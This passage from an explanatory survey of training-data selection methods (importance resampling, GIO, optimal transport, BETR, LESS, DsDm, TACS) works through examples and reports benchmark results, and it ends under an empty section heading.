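Keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity is a simple baseline that has been hard to beat. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) instead selected pairs by how informative they were relative to the whole pool. Keeping a quarter of the smallest pool raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 to 8 points from a base of 2.5%, but average performance over the 38 tasks hardly changed, and the method didn't beat CLIP similarity.

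*Data Filtering Networks* (2023) studies networks that accept or reject one pair at a time. It judges a filter by the performance of a new model trained only on the pairs it keeps, rather than by the filter's accuracy as a classifier. One such network was the strongest baseline in the 2025 classifier study. Because these filters evaluate each pair separately, they can't account for how many similar pairs remain, and could remove most of the examples of an uncommon style.

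*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) provides some evidence of such blind spots. It compared four CLIP models and found that one trained on data selected by a filtering network was unusually vulnerable to severe geometric changes. The paper suggests that the filter may have excluded partly hidden objects. This hypothesis is worth testing, but with only four models and no direct check of the discarded images, the paper does not establish that filtering caused the vulnerability.

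Developers who know what tasks a model is for can sometimes remove the least relevant images without much loss in performance. In the 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a model on the 100 million LAION images most similar to six benchmarks, and it performed about as well as one trained on 200 million. Because they chose the images to suit those benchmarks, the result doesn't show that the smaller set would work as well for other uses.

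Developers can also keep every source and adjust the proportions. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits formulas to the losses of small models trained on different mixtures, then uses those formulas to predict the losses of larger models, including models trained on noisy web captions, cleaner captions and synthetic captions. Searching for a good mixture this way takes less compute, but the best proportions still depend on which loss the developer wants to minimize.

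*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found such a conflict in models trained on text, images and video. The model trained on the full mixture was best at answering questions about images. But models trained on any of the mixtures were worse than the text-only model at predicting an unfamiliar collection of texts. Adding video did less harm than adding captioned images. The researchers suspect the captions caused the harm rather than the images, because captions change the kind of text the model learns from.

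The filter's own training data is another source of bias. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) points out that OpenAI's CLIP is biased toward older events and that its training data isn't public. The paper instead trains a CLIP model that repeatedly filters its own training set as it learns. It also questions whether filtering saves any data after counting the examples needed to train the filter.

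## Selecting data whose features match the target

Filters that score one example at a time can't control the mix of content that remains. Another family of methods starts from a sample of the target and selects candidate data that collectively resembles it. These methods differ in which features they compare and how they measure resemblance.

### The closest mixture

As an invented example, suppose the target text is 50% news, 30% fiction and 20% code, and a developer has three sources with different proportions.

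| | News | Fiction | Code | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
| Source A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Source B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Source C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Equal parts of all three | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 57% A, 33% B, 10% C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last column is the KL divergence from the target to each row, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For the equal mixture it is

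$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.333} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.367} \approx 0.08$$

Let a be the weight on source A in a mixture that matches the target exactly. The other two sources are both 10% news, so the mixture's share of news is 0.1 + 0.7a. This equals the target's share of 0.5 when a is 4/7, or about 57%. The same calculation for fiction gives source B a weight of 1/3, which leaves 2/21 for source C.

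The mixture with the smallest divergence is the *projection* of the target onto the set of mixtures the sources can form. It doesn't always match the target exactly. For example, no mixture could match a target of 90% news, 5% fiction and 5% code, because no source has more than 80% news. The projection would then be source A alone, with a remaining divergence of about 0.04 nats.

Source C is the farthest from the original target but still belongs in the best mixture, because its differences from the target offset opposite differences in the rest of the mixture. Matching also leaves some data unused: with 1,000 documents from each source, the largest set with the right proportions has 1,750 documents, which excludes the other 1,250.

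The developer may not know the proportions in either the sources or the target. *Mix and Match* (2019) searches over source weights by repeatedly splitting the range of mixtures into smaller parts. The method is based on the idea that if some mixture of the sources reproduces the validation data, training on that mixture should give the lowest validation loss.

Three proportions also describe text only crudely. The divergence would still be zero if the news in source A were football reports and the target's news covered court cases. Practical methods therefore compare many more features.

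### Importance resampling

If the three sources are already in one pool, the developer can get the same mixture by drawing documents with probabilities proportional to the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is how common a document's type is in the target and q is how common that type is in the pool. This works as long as the sample is small compared with the pool. When the pool is the equal mixture, the weights are 1.5 for news, 1 for fiction and 0.55 for code. Keeping only the documents with the highest weights would select only news.

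Most real documents are unique, so nobody can count how often each one occurs in the target. The intensive-care study faced a similar problem and trained a classifier to estimate the ratio. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) counts words instead. Its method, DSIR, has five steps.

1. List every word and every pair of neighbouring words in a document. "I love Montreal", an example from *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025), gives three words and two pairs.
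2. Use a hash function (a fixed rule that turns text into a number) to put each item in one of 10,000 buckets, and count the items in each bucket.
3. Count how often each bucket occurs in the target sample and in the candidate data.
4. Compute the document's weight from these frequencies.
5. Draw the required number of documents without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

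If z_j is the number of a document's items in bucket j, and p_j and q_j are the bucket's frequencies in the target and the candidate data, the weight is

$$w(x) = \prod_j \left(\frac{p_j}{q_j}\right)^{z_j}$$

For example, suppose one bucket is three times as common in the target as in the candidate data, and another is half as common. A document with two items in the first bucket and one in the second gets a weight of 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 4.5. The formula assumes that items occur independently, which is false for language but makes the method fast. DSIR selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a large text collection, in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine.

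Xie and colleagues first used DSIR to adapt RoBERTa, an existing language model, to eight classification tasks on scientific papers, news and reviews. For each task, they selected 25 million passages that resembled the task's unlabelled training texts, continued pretraining RoBERTa on those passages, and then fine-tuned it on the task. The table shows the average F1 score.

| Extra pretraining data | Average F1 |
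|---|---|
| None | 82.2 |
| Random passages | 82.6 |
| Collections chosen by experts | 83.5 |
| Passages a classifier ranked closest to the target | 83.7 |
| DSIR | 83.8 |

DSIR beat random selection by 1.2 points, but about four-fifths of that gain came from two of the eight tasks. Its lead over the simpler classifier ranking is too small to be good evidence that DSIR is better.

In a second test, the team trained models from scratch, with Wikipedia and books as the target. DSIR averaged 82.3% on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and random selection averaged 80.3%. Keeping the passages with the highest weights instead of sampling by weight gave 81.4%, which fits the idea that a model needs the target's variety as well as its most typical passages.

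DSIR lowered performance when it selected data for the wrong target. Xie and colleagues tested the data selected for each task on every other task. The worst match lowered F1 by 6% on average, and by 30% for a task about politically biased news. When the data came from a different field, such as biomedical text for a review task, average F1 was 81.2, which was a point below the score with no extra pretraining and also below the score with random passages.

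*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that DSIR also favours short documents, because it adds up one log ratio per item and these ratios are negative on average for ordinary candidate text. If the average is −0.1, a typical document with 100 items has a weight of e^−10, while one with 200 items has a weight of e^−20, about 22,000 times smaller. Xie and colleagues split the Pile into passages of 128 words, which should largely avoid this bias. Using the mean log ratio instead of the sum also reduces it, but in the 2026 paper this version still did worse on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test outside the target it was matching.

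### Adding examples that reduce the divergence

DSIR weights each document without considering which others it has already chosen. Gradient Information Optimization (*GIO*; Everaert and Potts, 2023) instead repeatedly adds the examples that most reduce the KL divergence from the target to the selected set.

Testing every candidate at every step would be too slow. If each test took 0.1 seconds, a single step with a million candidates would take more than a day. GIO uses two shortcuts, clustering the data and searching for an ideal point.

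1. Convert every example to an embedding, group the embeddings into clusters (usually 1,500), and represent each cluster by its centre.
2. Start with an empty set, or with data the developer has already decided to use.
3. Search the embedding space for the point that would reduce the divergence most if it were added. This point needn't be a real example, so the search can follow the gradient of the divergence downhill.
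4. Add the candidate cluster centre closest to that point.
5. Repeat until the divergence starts to rise, then select all the original examples in the chosen clusters.

GIO estimates the divergence by comparing each target example's distance to the nearest selected example with its distance to the nearest other example in the target sample. If the first distance is much larger, the selection does not cover that part of the target.

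GIO can select no examples at all, unlike methods that take a fixed number. In simulations by Everaert and Potts, it selected nothing when every candidate was far from the target, and 96% of the candidates when they came from the same distribution as the target.

The best addition also depends on the data the model has already been trained on. Suppose a developer has trained on 900 documents from the equal mixture (300 news, 270 fiction and 330 code) and can add 300 more. The 330 code documents are already more than a set of 1,200 matching the target would contain, so the best addition is about 244 news documents, 56 fiction and no code. This addition is quite unlike the target, but it brings the total closer to the target than 300 documents in the target's own proportions would.

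Everaert and Potts tested GIO on translation from English to French and German. The target sample contained about 12,000 sentences from earlier translation contests. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Language | Training pairs | BLEU, GIO | BLEU, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5.6 million | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| French | 14 million | 42.2 | 41.4 |
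| French | 21 million | 42.3 | 41.7 |
| French | 35 million (all) | – | 41.8 |
| German | 0.7 million | 24.3 | 24.0 |
| German | 1.7 million | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| German | 2.5 million | 27.9 | 27.3 |
| German | 4 million (all) | – | 28.2 |

GIO beat a random sample of the same size every time, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. With French, it also beat the full dataset while using 40% of it. The full-data scores come from another team's 2017 paper, so small differences in training could explain part of that gain. With German, training on the full dataset was best, and a keyword search called BM25 beat GIO on the smallest set (24.9 against 24.3).

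Among sets of the same size, those with a lower divergence usually produced better translations, with exceptions. On the smallest French sets, a pruning method had the lowest divergence but scored only 40.3, barely above random. On the smallest German sets, GIO had by far the lowest divergence, but BM25's selection produced better translations. In a test on clothing photographs, GIO's selection had a higher divergence than a random one (771 against 740) but gave slightly better accuracy (92.2% against 91.5%). The divergence also does not reflect the amount of data. GIO's largest French selection had a higher divergence than its smallest but produced better translations.

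GIO also helped find realistic examples in a noisy pool. To train a spelling corrector, Everaert and Potts mixed equal numbers of sentences with realistic and unrealistic artificial typing errors, and used 40,000 real mistakes as the target. Of the sentences GIO selected, 73% had realistic errors, compared with 54–59% for three other methods. This worked because the unrealistic errors were visible in the input.

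### Optimal transport

KL divergence treats news, fiction and code as equally different from one another, while optimal transport accounts for how far apart they are. If each distribution is a pile of sand, optimal transport measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. The equal mixture has 0.167 too much code and 0.167 too little news, so turning it into the target means moving 0.167 from code to news. The work is 0.167 if the two types are a distance of 1 apart and 0.5 if they are 3 apart, but the KL divergence is 0.08 either way. KL divergence also becomes infinite if the selected data lacks a type that the target contains, while the work stays finite and depends on the distance to the nearest substitute.

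Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, used transport to value individual training examples without training a model. Their cost of matching a training example with a validation example includes the labels:

$$C = d(x_t, x_v) + c\,W\big(\mu_t(\cdot\mid y_t),\ \mu_v(\cdot\mid y_v)\big)$$

The first part is the distance between the two inputs. The second is a constant c times the transport distance between all training inputs with the first example's label and all validation inputs with the second's. Suppose a training photograph of a cat is identical to one in the validation set but is labeled "dog". The first part is zero, but the second is large if dogs in the training set look different from cats in the validation set, so the mislabeled photograph is still far from its validation copy.

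The program that computes the transport distance also produces a number for each training example. Subtracting the average of the other examples' numbers from an example's own number gives its *calibrated gradient*, the rate at which the total distance would change if that example had more weight. If three examples have the numbers 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their gradients are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45. Giving the first example more weight would increase the training set's distance from the target, so it is the one to remove. These gradients hold only for limited changes, so a developer who removes many examples has to recompute them.

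Just and colleagues report that their method detects mislabelled, noisy and deliberately corrupted examples better and much faster than earlier methods. They also prove that a model's validation loss is at most its training loss, plus a multiple of the transport distance between the training and validation sets, plus an error term. The error term is small only if similar inputs usually have the same label in both sets, so the bound is least informative under concept shift.

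LAVA needs the full data, but sellers often show a buyer only a sample. *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (Kang, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to this case. The buyer trains models on various mixtures of the samples, measures each mixture's transport distance to the validation data, and fits a line that predicts accuracy from distance. Doing this at two sample sizes shows how quickly each mixture improves with more data. For example, if a mixture gives 50% accuracy with 1,000 examples and 56% with 2,000, the method assumes every doubling adds 6 points, so it predicts 68% with 8,000. The buyer can then adjust the mixture step by step to maximize the predicted accuracy at the size they can afford.

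For CIFAR-10 mixtures unlike those used to fit the line, the basic method's predictions were off by 2.0 points on average. A version with extra terms for each source was off by 1.3, and the methods Kang and colleagues compared it with were off by 2.9 to 6.0. The basic method needed about 15 trained models. Kang and colleagues also improved accuracy by 3% over existing methods when choosing 50,000 images from a 100-class version of ImageNet after seeing 10,000 from each source.

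In these experiments, the three sources contained different classes, so the distance mostly had to detect whether the training set had the right balance of classes. Sources that cover the same classes in subtly different ways would be a harder test. The method also assumes that sellers provide honest samples.

*Get more for less* (2024) uses transport to select data for a pretrained language model. Like GIO with a non-empty starting set, it favours examples that matter for the target and are rare in the pretraining data, rather than those that most resemble the target. Further training on 10,000 such examples reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's output by 30%. On eight specialized classification tasks, 150,000 examples raised average performance by only 1.13%.

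### Ranking web pages by similarity to a benchmark

The largest test of matching is *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which uses standard benchmarks as the target. Its method, BETR, embeds the benchmarks' training questions and a sample of 10 million web documents. It ranks the documents by their similarity to each question, then scores each document by its best rank for any question. Finally, it trains a simple word-based classifier to predict which documents have high scores, so the developer can filter trillions of words with little compute.

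The team trained more than 500 models of various sizes and compared how much computation it took to reach the same average score on ten benchmarks with each dataset. Training on data selected by BETR took about a fifth of the computation that unfiltered data required, and was 1.8 to 2.8 times as efficient as using strong existing filters. The improvement over unfiltered data ranged from a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The team suggests that matching works best when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents.

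These gains don't seem to come from leaked test questions. Removing documents that overlapped with the test sets changed the average by only 0.2 points, and targeting training questions worked as well as targeting test questions.

The matching method mattered more than the choice of embedding model. Comparing documents with individual questions gave an average score of 62.2, while comparing them with one average embedding per benchmark gave 59.5, and using a single average embedding for all benchmarks gave 58.3. An average embedding can lie in a region with few real questions, so a document close to it may not resemble any of them.

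Larger models did best with less filtering. The team tried keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the text. With 10^20 arithmetic operations of training, the best choice was 3%. It rose to 10% around 10^22 and 30% around 10^23. The fitted rule is

$$F = 4\times10^{-5}\times C^{0.25}$$

where F is the percentage to keep and C is the number of operations, so ten times the computation calls for keeping about 1.8 times as much. The figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation, because the largest models used for the fit took 6 × 10^21 operations. When the team kept model size fixed and trained on more text, the best percentage rose much more slowly. This suggests that larger models can make better use of loosely matched text, which would fit the idea that limited capacity makes such data costly. The analysis also assumes an unlimited supply of text, and a developer who runs out has another reason to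 filter less.

Models often did badly when their training data was selected to match targets chosen for their apparent quality. The next table gives average scores on the ten benchmarks for 7-billion-parameter models trained on text selected to resemble other material.

| Target | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (no filtering) | 56.0 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 52.3 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 52.6 |
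| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| Mathematics exercises | 60.4 |
| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |

Selecting data to match GitHub or arXiv gave worse results than no filtering, and matching Wikipedia made no difference. DSIR had gained 2 points on GLUE by matching Wikipedia and books, but with much smaller models and different tests, so both results may be right.

Matching a narrow target can also raise the score on that target and lower others. When the team matched only LAMBADA, accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, was 26%, about the same as guessing, compared with 49% when they matched all ten benchmarks. Even ten benchmarks were a narrow target. The model trained on data matched to all ten scored 44.2 on a separate set of tests, below both the strongest existing filter (46.3) and the version of BETR that matched those other tests (46.4).

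### When random selection is hard to beat

If the training data already match the target, matching has no mismatch to correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish improving the best result a model can eventually reach from reaching the same result with less data. In their simplified model, a linear classifier learns from two sources. With unlimited data, the best mixture has the same proportions as the target, even if one source is harder to learn from. With less data, taking more from the harder source can help, but that benefit disappears as the dataset grows.

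They found a similar pattern in language models. When the target contained equal parts of seven kinds of text, sampling them equally gave an average perplexity of 19.71. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Five published methods for adjusting the proportions scored between 19.66 and 20.17, with a margin of error of about 0.15. Three did worse than equal sampling, and the other two did better by less than the margin of error.

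Wang and colleagues propose a check that a developer can run before selecting data. The developer trains a model on the unselected data and compares its loss on the target with its loss on the training data. Because some texts are simply harder to predict, the developer then subtracts an independent reference model's gap on the same texts. If a clear gap remains, selection may produce a lasting improvement. If almost none remains, random data will probably do about as well as selected data in the long run, though the check can miss some mismatches.

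Average scores can exaggerate the benefit of matching. *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 20% of an instruction dataset. Averaged over 13 tests, the matched subset reached 105.5% of the full dataset's performance, compared with 98.3% for a random subset. HotpotQA, a question-answering test, inflates both averages because the full dataset scored only 8.8 on it and both subsets scored roughly twice that. Without HotpotQA, the matched subset reaches about 97%, which is still better than the random subset's roughly 91% but worse than using all the data.

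### What matching inputs cannot detect

DSIR, GIO and BETR compare inputs and ignore labels. For translation, GIO compares only the English sentences, so it would treat a pair with a typical English sentence as an ideal example even if the French translation were wrong.

These methods also can't detect when two sources follow different labelling rules. In one version of Wang and colleagues' model, the training inputs look just like the target's, but a different linear rule assigns their labels. If the two rules are 18° apart, they disagree on a tenth of the inputs. A classifier trained on all the data would learn the wrong rule, however much data there was. In the model, a selection method given the target's rule removed the conflicting examples and did better than using everything, even with unlimited data.

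LAVA can detect some of these problems because its cost includes labels, but this means it needs labelled validation data. It also compares whole classes, so its cost would hardly change between two labelling rules that disagree only on a few borderline cases.

The target sample may have gaps. If 2% of the target's documents are legal texts, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. A method that matches the sample closely will then avoid legal texts, and the divergence it computes will not reflect the gap. Everaert and Potts warn that a narrow target sample can make a model perform poorly on inputs outside it. They suggest starting from a random part of the training data, as they did in some of their translation tests, or adding evenly spread points to the target sample. Both bring in some data that matching the sample alone would not select, but they make the match looser.

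## Selecting data by its effect on the target loss

Training data can closely resemble the target and still teach a model little. If the model already answers a type of question almost perfectly, more questions of that type will hardly change its weights, while an example that looks quite different may teach a skill the target task requires. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give an example where the target is a question in Bengali about a short passage. Two methods that select similar text picked Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. The paper's method picked an English example that also required answering a question from a passage.

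The alternative to matching is to choose data by its effect. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, state the goal as finding the subset S of n candidates that gives the lowest target loss after training:

$$S^* = \arg\min_{|S|=n}\ L_{\text{target}}(\text{model trained on } S)$$

There are too many subsets to test, so practical methods estimate each example's *influence*, the change in target loss caused by adding or removing that example.

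### Following the gradient

The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each of the model's weights increases. Training on an example z moves the weights a small step against z's gradient, from θ to θ − η∇ℓ(z), where η is the step size. If the step is small enough, the target loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big\langle \nabla L_{\text{target}},\ \nabla \ell(z)\big\rangle$$

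The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose a model has two weights, the target gradient is (1, 0) and η is 0.1.

| Candidate's gradient | Inner product | Change in target loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0.8) | −0.5 | +0.05 |

The first candidate helps and the second has no effect. The third hurts because fitting it moves the first weight in the wrong direction for the target.

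An example's gradient also depends on its label. If a two-class logistic classifier assigns both classes equal probability for an example, swapping the label exactly reverses the gradient, so mislabeling a helpful example makes it equally harmful.

The formula describes a single step from the current weights. Over a training run, the weights and gradients change, so an example that helps early may do nothing later.

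### LESS step by step

Xia and colleagues developed LESS to select data for instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a language model on instructions paired with good answers. The method needs a few examples of the target task and a large pool of candidates. The first difficulty is that the gradients depend on the weights during training, which depend on data the method has not yet chosen. To avoid this, LESS first trains the model briefly on random data.

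1. **Warm up.** Train the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, saving a copy after each. LESS uses LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.
2. **Compute gradients.** For each saved copy, compute the gradient of every candidate and every target example with respect to the LoRA weights. For the candidates, convert the gradient into the step that Adam, the usual training algorithm, would take.
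3. **Compress them.** Multiply each gradient by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which shortens it to 8,192 numbers. This is a "random projection", but it only saves storage and plays no part in matching the target. It works because it roughly preserves inner products.
4. **Score the candidates.** Compare each candidate with the average gradient of the target examples, and add up the results over the four copies. If the target has several subtasks, keep the candidate's best score on any of them.
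5. **Select.** Train the final model on the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

The score of a candidate z is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\eta_i\,\cos\big(\bar g_i,\ \Gamma_i(z)\big)$$

where η_i is the average learning rate in pass i, ḡ_i is the average target gradient and Γ_i(z) is the candidate's Adam step. The cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors. Without that division, LESS would favour short answers, because they tend to have larger gradients, and this made the final models markedly worse.

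The pool contained about 270,000 examples from four public collections. The targets were MMLU, TyDiQA (questions about passages in nine languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). For TyDiQA, the team had only nine target examples, one for each language. The table shows the scores of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after training on different selections.

| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
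|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% chosen by keyword search (BM25) | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% chosen by importance resampling (DSIR) | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| 5% with the most similar hidden states (RDS) | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| 5% chosen by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| The whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

RDS compares the model's internal representations of the examples. Like DSIR, it did worse than random selection on all three tests.

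Across three base models and three tests, LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat the whole pool in five. With Mistral-7B, it beat the whole pool on all three tests. But a random 5% of the data also beat the whole pool on BBH with that model, by 54.5 to 53.0, so part of the gain on BBH came from using less data rather than from choosing it well.

Without the warm-up, LESS did hardly better than random selection. Using gradients from the original Llama model gave an average score of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random data. The usual warm-up gave 49.3, and warming up on the whole pool raised that to 50.5 but took much more computation. Xia and colleagues also warn that a lower target loss doesn't always mean more correct answers, and that LESS gives two identical examples the same high score even though the second probably adds little.

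### Datamodels

LESS adds up estimates of individual steps. A *datamodel* instead predicts the loss at the end of training from the list of examples in the training set. Engstrom and colleagues use a linear datamodel, which gives every candidate i a fixed weight τ_i:

$$\hat L_{\text{target}}(S) = \sum_{i\in S}\tau_i$$

To select n examples, the developer takes the n candidates with the lowest weights. For example, if three candidates have weights of −0.03, +0.01 and −0.02 and the developer can use two, they take the first and third. The formula assumes that an example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set, so it has the same problem with duplicates as LESS.

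Training many models on random subsets and fitting a regression to their losses would give the weights, but it would take too much compute for web data. The team instead used an estimator called TRAK, which they applied to the gradients of four small trained models with 125 million parameters each. The candidates were about 217 million passages from C4, a filtered crawl of the web.

The first test trained a 125-million-parameter model on data selected for one task at a time. DsDm improved performance on all four tasks. DSIR and a classifier trained to recognize target-like text did about as well as DsDm on LAMBADA, but they did not beat random selection on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, or on a set of algorithm problems.

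The selected passages show why similarity can mislead. For SQuAD, the two matching methods selected encyclopedia-like prose. DsDm selected text that looks less like SQuAD but contains something like questions and answers, such as a dictionary definition and a sofa advertisement that included a question. For two other tasks, many of its selections looked like nonsense. DsDm also rejected some passages that contained questions and answers, and training on its rejected passages gave worse results than training on random ones.

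In the second test, Engstrom and colleagues selected data for LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy trivia questions together, then tested models on 15 benchmarks that the selection hadn't targeted. DSIR and the classifier used the target their developers had proposed, a mixture of Wikipedia, books and selected web pages that many developers regard as high-quality text. The averages below are based on the paper's accuracies for each benchmark.

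| Selection method | Model size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.3 billion | 36.3% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 1.3 billion | 36.4% |
| Classifier, high-quality text | 1.3 billion | 35.6% |
| DSIR, high-quality text | 1.3 billion | 35.2% |
| DsDm | 1.3 billion | 38.3% |
| Random, with twice the computation | 1.8 billion | 38.3% |

Selecting data for its similarity to high-quality sources worked slightly worse than selecting at random, while DsDm improved performance about as much as doubling the computation would. Its advantage came entirely from six tests of reading comprehension and general knowledge, the skills that SQuAD and Jeopardy also test. On the other nine benchmarks, it performed the same as random selection on average.

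Neither DSIR nor the classifier beat random selection even when given DsDm's three tasks as the target, so the choice of target doesn't explain why these matching methods failed. The problem may be their simple word-based features rather than matching itself, because BETR, which matches embeddings, did much better than unfiltered data.

### Do small models' influences carry over to large ones?

LESS and DsDm can both use a small model to choose data for a larger one, which saves a lot of computation if the same data helps both models. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this by training models of various sizes on ten datasets. Six each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and the other four came from selection methods. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for a model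 with 760 million parameters.

The small models' losses generally tracked those of the large model. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model correlated closely with the large model's, though it took only 1/175 as much computation to train. The smallest model, with 40 million parameters, was also a good predictor on four test sets, but a weaker one on SQuAD and TriviaQA. On two benchmarks, some small models answered no better than chance, yet their losses still showed which datasets would help the large model.

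Khaddaj and colleagues also used DsDm with models of 125 million parameters and up to choose data for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected data beat random data regardless of the size of the model that chose it, but the benefit began to shrink when the smaller model used about a quarter of the large model's training computation.

The evidence is weaker for predictions about individual examples. On ImageNet, the team predicted how a classifier's loss on each test image would vary between random training subsets. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.21 with the actual losses when they came from the large classifier itself, and 0.19 when they came from one a thousand times smaller. The small model's predictions were almost as accurate as the large one's, but both were rough. Some of the error is unavoidable, because training the same network twice on the same data gives slightly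 different results.

### Weighting examples together

Scoring each candidate separately ignores how examples combine. Suppose the target loss is ½(a² + b²), the weights (a, b) start at (1, 0), and three candidates have gradients of (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The target gradient is (1, 0), so all three get the same first-order score. One gradient descent step of size 0.5 on the summed loss of the two identical candidates moves the weights to (0, −1), where the target loss is 0.5, the same as at the start. If the step uses one candidate of each kind instead, the weights move to (0, 0), where the target loss is zero.

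Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, account for such combinations by choosing the weights w on all candidates at once. They minimize

$$-p^\top w + \frac{\eta}{2}\,w^\top Q\,w$$

Here p contains each candidate's inner product with the target gradient. Q measures how pairs of candidates interact, given the curvature of the target loss.

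Minimizing this without restrictions gives some candidates negative or very large weights. In a small test on a linear model, those weights stopped being useful after one training step. Nikdan and colleagues therefore require the weights to be non-negative and to average 1, and add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to discourage concentrating weight on a few examples.

The three candidates in the earlier table, with inner products of 0.9, 0 and −0.5, show the effect of the penalty. Without Q, the best weights are 3, 0 and 0 if λ is 0.1, and 2.4, 0.6 and 0 if λ is 0.5. If λ is 1, they are about 1.77, 0.87 and 0.37, so even the harmful candidate gets some weight. A strong penalty protects against errors in the estimated influences but gives more weight to harmful data.

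For language models, Nikdan and colleagues found that the learning rate was so small that the Q term made almost no difference, so they dropped it, which leaves a first-order method like LESS. Its main advantage is speed, because it computes accurate influences only for a small set of "landmark" examples and estimates the rest from their similarity to the landmarks in an embedding that takes less compute. In tests with Llama and Qwen models, they report that it matched or beat the best existing methods in most cases, with selection up to 3.5 times faster.

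### When the warm-up data is bad

A random warm-up also makes the selection depend on chance. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran LESS with six different sets of warm-up data, keeping the pool, target examples and scoring rule the same. The overlap between any two runs' 500 highest-scoring candidates ranged from 7% to 67%, with a median of 42%. After training on the selected data, scores on TyDiQA ranged from 57.4 to 62.6, so an unlucky warm-up could make selection clearly worse than training on the whole pool, which gave 62.3.

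Their alternative, TACS, warms up on the target examples instead. Because there are so few of these, the method limits how much the model can change and uses held-out target examples to decide how long to train. It then scores each candidate by how much its loss fell as the model adapted to the target:

$$s(z) = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}}(z)-\ell_{\text{last}}(z)}{\ell_{\text{first}}(z)}$$

The two losses come from the first and last saved copies of the model. A candidate whose loss fell from 2.0 to 1.5 scores 0.25, while one whose loss fell from 4.0 to 3.4 scores 0.15. The score still measures gradient alignment, since the loss on a candidate falls when the steps that help the target also help that candidate. But TACS needs only the candidates' losses, which take much less computation than their gradients.

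Yang and colleagues also tested TACS with wrong labels. They randomly replaced 40% of the labels in a pool of CIFAR-10 images and used a network pretrained on ImageNet to select 500 images. TACS lost much less accuracy than LESS and a similar gradient method called TracIn, and was better at filtering out mislabelled images. With clean labels, the three methods did about equally well.

LESS warms up on the pool, so it learns from the wrong labels before scoring the candidates. TACS warms up on target images instead. As the model gets better at recognizing cats, its loss on a cat labeled "dog" should rise. This works only if the target labels are correct. Random errors are also probably easier to detect than the systematic mistakes of a human or a weak classifier.

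Results for instruction tuning were mixed. The team selected data for Llama-3.2-3B from four separate pools, and the table shows the average score across them.

| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 56.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 |
| The whole pool | 54.4 | 52.0 | 47.3 |
| Random selection | 55.7 | 48.1 | 47.4 |
| LESS | 55.7 | 59.7 | 47.6 |
| TACS | 56.1 | 60.9 | 47.9 |

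On TyDiQA, both selection methods gained more than 11 points over random data. On MMLU and BBH, none of the training data raised the average above the base model's, so selection could at most reduce the drop in score.

TACS took 58 GPU-hours to select data from the four pools for the three targets, compared with 187 for LESS. But LESS can reuse its candidate gradients for every new target, whereas TACS has to repeat its warm-up and scoring. By the paper's formulas, TACS needs more compute than LESS when a developer selects from a single pool for seven or more targets.

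### Larger pools and simpler methods

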